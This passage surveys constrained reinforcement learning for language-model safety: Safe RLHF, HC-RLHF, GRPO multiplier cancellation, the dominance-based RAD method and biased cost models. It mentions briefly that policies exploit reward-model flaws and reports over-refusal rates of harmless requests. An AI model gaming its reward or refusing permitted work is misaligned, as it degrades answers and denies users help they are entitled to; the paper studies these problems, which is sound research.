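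*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also compares whole returns, but uses first-order dominance. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In this method, the expert's return should dominate the learner's under the inferred reward. This is hard to enforce directly during learning, so the method penalises violations.

### When nothing dominates the benchmark

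An ambitious benchmark may leave no feasible policy. *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport* (2025) proposes choosing a feasible distribution as close as possible, in transport distance, to the set of distributions that dominate the benchmark. Transport distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far.

In the simplest version, the distance is the average amount by which the outcomes must change. For second-order dominance, it equals the largest violation of any shortfall inequality. A smaller improvement can't be enough, because raising outcomes by an average of δ reduces the shortfall at any level by at most δ. An average increase equal to the largest violation is enough if all of it is used to raise the worst outcomes to a common floor.

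Suppose the saw's benchmark is 1 unit of damage with certainty, medium work does 1.01 units, and slow work is unavailable. No plan dominates the benchmark, so the linear program is infeasible, and solving it doesn't show which plan comes closest. The relaxation selects medium work because its distance from dominating the benchmark is 0.01, compared with 9 for fast work.

The paper derives explicit distance formulas for second-order dominance and uses them in a numerical method for general optimisation problems. For a CMDP with a known model, the simplest version adds only one variable to the linear program, a slack that the designer subtracts from the right-hand side of every shortfall inequality. The designer finds the smallest slack that makes the program feasible, then maximises the reward with that slack fixed.

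## How are these constraints used to train language models?

A language model fits the framework if the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a policy in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which gives a reference model π_ref. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt x, and a second network, the reward model r, learns to score the preferred answer higher. It estimates the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ as 1/(1 + exp(r(x,y′) − r(x,y))). Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

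E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Without this penalty, the language model tends to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its answers get worse.

In language model training, a run usually consists of one prompt and one answer, so dominance for a random step is the same as dominance for the whole return, though the two differ for a robot.

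### Safe RLHF

With a single reward model, the people comparing answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

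The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings train a cost model c. Rankings determine only differences in cost, because adding the same number to every cost would leave every predicted preference unchanged. Safe RLHF therefore also trains the cost model on the safety labels, to push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

The designers' original aim was c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they relaxed it to a limit on the expected cost,

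E[c(x,y)] ≤ −d,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. They trained the language model with a version of PPO-Lagrangian, which updates the multiplier along the way.

Dai, Pan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with three rounds of this method, collecting new adversarial prompts before the later rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The team tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text.

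A weakness of the relaxed limit, as of any limit on a mean, is that low-cost answers can offset a high-cost one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 offset one with a cost of 45.

### A safety test before release

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples during training, so the finished model may still exceed the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

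average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.

K is larger when the training batches or the set of held-out prompts is small. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

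For example, suppose τ = 0 and the permitted failure probability is 10%. If 4,000 held-out answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the upper bound is about −0.3 and the model passes. If the average is −0.1 instead, the bound is about 0.1, so the model fails even though its measured average is below the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning an unsafe model is at most the chosen limit. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A model counts as unsafe if its expected learned cost is above τ, so a model that gives rare but very harmful answers can pass.

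In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the test and none turned out to be unsafe. Thirty trials are only enough to show that the failure rate is probably below about 10%, the rate the method was set to allow. In one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It rated them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

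### Keeping the multiplier effective

The KL penalty removes the ties that made the machine's policy jump between extremes. For a fixed multiplier λ, the priced problem has a single best policy,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A network cannot represent this policy exactly, so training approaches it in small steps while λ also changes. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that Safe RLHF therefore has no guarantee for its final model. Their method first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to correct the actual updates, which damps the oscillation. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum if it can take any form. For a network, it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum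 whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

A different problem arises with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel the multiplier λ. Suppose the reward for an answer to a harmful request is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help, and the penalty is λp. Two answers with p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 then score 0.9 and 0.7 when λ = 0, and 0.5 and −0.5 when λ = 4. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after standardisation, so the higher multiplier has no effect.

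In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) observed this in a model that reads images and text. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO with no limit.

When reward and cost measure different things, the multiplier does not cancel completely, but its effective size depends on how much each quantity varies within the group. Raising one multiplier also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) avoids this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This method kept closer to the limits in a grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, with equal or better performance, although the result isn't exactly the original Lagrangian.

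*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies this method to language-model agents that make clinical decisions, where failing to escalate an urgent case is a safety violation. The researchers capped the safety multiplier at 6 because it would otherwise have grown large enough to destabilise training. The cap means the safety limit may not hold, so they report the resulting safety levels directly.

Several methods avoid adjusting a multiplier during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the two answers wherever annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then trains the model on the corrected preference pairs without reinforcement learning. LARA, from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates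 its answer.

### Limits on bad answers

Some recent methods try to improve a model's worst answers rather than its average answer. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF, introduced in 2024, that uses CVaR as its objective, meaning that it maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of answers.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to preserve safety when a developer fine-tunes a model for a new task. The constraint applies to a set of harmful or sensitive prompts, each paired with a safe answer. The log-probability of the safe answer may fall more than 0.1 below its value under the reference model for at most 5% of the pairs.

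A count of violations has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a quantity that is never smaller:

average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)) ≤ 0.05.

With these numbers the expression simplifies to 10 · max(0, Δ), so the constraint limits the average deterioration to at most 0.005. Improvements on some prompts don't offset deterioration on others. In the terms of earlier sections, this is a single shortfall limit, and it is stricter than the chance constraint. If one pair in 100 has Δ = 0.5 and the rest are unchanged, that pair alone brings the average to the limit, although only 1% of pairs are above the threshold.

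The algorithm computes the ordinary fine-tuning step and changes that step only if it would bring the model too close to the limit, adding the smallest correction that prevents this. It therefore has no multiplier that accumulates past violations. The guarantee requires exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches. In tests on three models and three tasks, where half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the method outperformed seven earlier defences.

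### A dominance term for the whole cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's entire cost distribution with the reference model's. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Its aim is first-order dominance, which here means that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. Let Q_π(q) be the q-quantile of the cost of π's answers, so that Q_π(0.9) is the cost that only the worst tenth exceed. RAD maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to

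G = ∫₀¹ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ.

G adds up the improvements over all quantiles where the new model does better. Suppose four reference answers have costs of −2, 0, 3 and 9, and four new answers have costs of −4, −1, 4 and 5. Compared in order, three of the new answers are better, by 2, 1 and 4, and one is worse by 1. G counts only the improvements, so it is 7/4 = 1.75.

G is also the minimum value of an optimal transport problem. A transport plan pairs the probability of the new answers with that of the reference answers, and a pair with new cost c and reference cost c′ has a penalty of max(0, c′ − c). Pairing the answers in order of cost gives the lowest total penalty, which equals G. G can therefore be computed by sorting, but the transport form is easy to smooth. RAD adds a small bonus for plans that spread probability over more pairs, which makes the result a differentiable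 function of the costs. The Sinkhorn algorithm then finds the best plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.

The training gradient combines two effects: how G changes when a quantile moves, and how the quantile moves when the network's parameters change. A quantile falls when answers with costs below it become more likely. The exact rate depends on the density of costs at that point, which is unknown, so the method leaves this factor out. Each answer then has the effective reward

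r̃(x,y) + λ · Σ_i g_i · 1[c(x,y) ≤ q_i],

where r̃ is the reward minus the KL penalty, q₁, …, q_N are estimated quantiles of the new model's cost, and g_i is the rate at which G rises as q_i falls. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Without smoothing, g_i is 1/N at quantiles that are better than the reference model's and 0 at the others. In the example, an answer with a cost of −4 gets a bonus of 0.75λ, a cost of −1 gets 0.5λ and a cost of 5 gets 0.25λ. Answers with a cost above 5 get no bonus, however high the cost is.

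Designers can also multiply the improvement at each quantile by a weight w(q), which gives G_w. The same weights define a risk measure,

ρ_w(C) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q_C(q) dq.

Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR at the 10% level. Weights such as 2q or 3q² include every quantile but emphasize the worse ones. If the weights never decrease as outcomes get worse, ρ_w is called a spectral risk measure.

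### Does the term enforce dominance?

A new model can satisfy the constraint even if some of its answers are far more harmful than any of the reference model's, because G excludes every quantile that gets worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0 and κ is 10, the value used in the experiments. If the new model has a cost of −20 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, then G = 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the constraint. Raising the cost of the harmful answers from 100 to 10,000 would leave G at 18.

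An ordinary limit on expected cost would do better here. The new model's mean cost is −8, so Safe RLHF with a matching limit of −10 would reject it. In fact, the unweighted constraint is always the looser of the two. Let R be the reverse violation, which adds up the deteriorations:

R = ∫₀¹ max(0, Q_π(q) − Q_ref(q)) dq.

Mean cost falls by G − R, so G is at least as large as that fall. A model that lowers mean cost by 10 therefore has G ≥ 10, but a model with G ≥ 10 may lower mean cost by less than 10 or even raise it.

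Weighting the tail reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With the CVaR weights, the model above fails, because every case in its worst 10% has a cost of 100. But a model with a cost of −20 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1% passes. Nine tenths of the cases in its worst 10% improve on the reference model by 20, so G_w = 18, even though its CVaR is 82 and the reference model's is 0.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues give the condition under which the constraint does control risk. For any weights,

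ρ_w(C_ref) − ρ_w(C_π) = G_w − R_w,

where R_w is the reverse violation with the same weights. If R_w is zero, G_w ≥ κ lowers the risk measure by at least κ. They write that reverse violations typically approach zero as training converges. The method does push in that direction for a while. In the first counterexample, answers with a cost of −20 earn a bonus of 0.9λ and answers with a cost of 100 earn none, so training makes the harmful answers rarer. But λ falls whenever G exceeds κ, and the pressure falls with it. Their result tables give G_w − R_w and not R_w itself, so it isn't clear whether the condition held.

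An upper limit on R would enforce dominance directly. A limit of zero would enforce it exactly, and a small positive limit would enforce it approximately. In the first counterexample, R is 10. For second-order dominance, designers could use Haskell and Jain's shortfall limits with the reference model's costs as the benchmark.

Even true dominance would not rule out more harmful answers on some topics, because the cost distribution pools all prompts. If a new model's answers are safer about insults but more harmful about weapons by the same amount, the overall distribution may not change.

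### What the experiments found

In their experiments, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, and used the result as both the starting model and the reference. They trained the reward and cost models on *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harm. They trained each variant with three random seeds. Since the starting model's mean cost was about 0, they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match κ = 10.

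The trained cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's answers. The table gives this percentage for each RAD variant, along with the results of a comparison with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. In that comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

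| Weights in RAD | Safe answers | Wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Near the 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

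The unweighted version did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, as one would expect from a looser constraint. Weighting the tail seems to help. The CVaR variant had the most safe answers, and its average cost over the worst tenth was lower than Safe RLHF's even though its overall mean cost was higher. Its lead on HarmBench is too small to be reliable, since the win and loss rates each varied by about seven points between seeds. The power and exponential variants have a clearer lead.

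The CVaR variant's answers were safe, but the reward model rated them less helpful than Safe RLHF's. It also rated the linear and 90th-percentile variants less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the other four were about as helpful.

RAD and Safe RLHF also differ in their training algorithms, not only in their constraints, which may account for some of the differences in their results. RAD used a simple policy gradient with two sampled answers per prompt, while Safe RLHF used an algorithm with a critic network.

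### When the cost model is wrong

Safe RLHF and many of its successors limit a learned harm score, so the limit is only as reliable as the score. The combined cost model that Dai, Pan and colleagues used for evaluation agreed with annotators on the ranking of 70% of answer pairs and on 86% of safety labels. If a policy produces harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the limit does not discourage them. An evaluation that uses the same cost model, such as the one behind the CVaR variant's 97% safety figure, also misses these answers.

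The cost model's zero point can also be wrong. HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models only on rankings, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses, so the training loss does not tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful. A limit of zero on the mean cost is therefore partly arbitrary. This affects RAD's constraint less, because adding the same constant to every cost shifts both distributions equally and leaves G unchanged.

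Han worked out how a biased scorer affects the multiplier. Suppose the limit on the rate of harmful answers is ε and the scorer overstates the true rate by b. If the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the measured rate equals ε, so the true rate is ε − b. With a limit of 10%, a scorer that understates the rate by 4 points allows a true rate of 14%. If the scorer overstates the rate so much that no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier rises to its cap, and the cap then determines the result. If the scorer understates the rate enough, the constraint never becomes active.

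Distorting a scorer's probabilities can make the limit meaningless even if the scorer still ranks answers in the same order. Han tested this by replacing each probability p with p^0.3, which inflates it, and both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Replacing p with p³ switched the constraint off, and 12.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5% with the undistorted scorer.

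The same thing happened with an ordinary scorer built from an open model. Han set limits of 10% on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the true rate was 2%, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores in the penalty and the multiplier update with an increasing function, fitted to about 200 labelled answers per question. In runs that also kept the multiplier from cancelling, the correction reduced harmful answers from 7.6% to 4.8%. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, they fell from 23.6% to 12.8%. The model trained with corrected scores refused 4% of 100 harmless but risky-looking requests. The untrained model, when instructed to decline harmful requests, had a similar harm rate of 5.0% but refused 25% of the same harmless requests.

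The bias can change as the policy learns, so Han collected the labels throughout a training run. Another language model produced the labels. Based on a human annotator's check of 200 answers, it identified an estimated 72% of the harmful ones.
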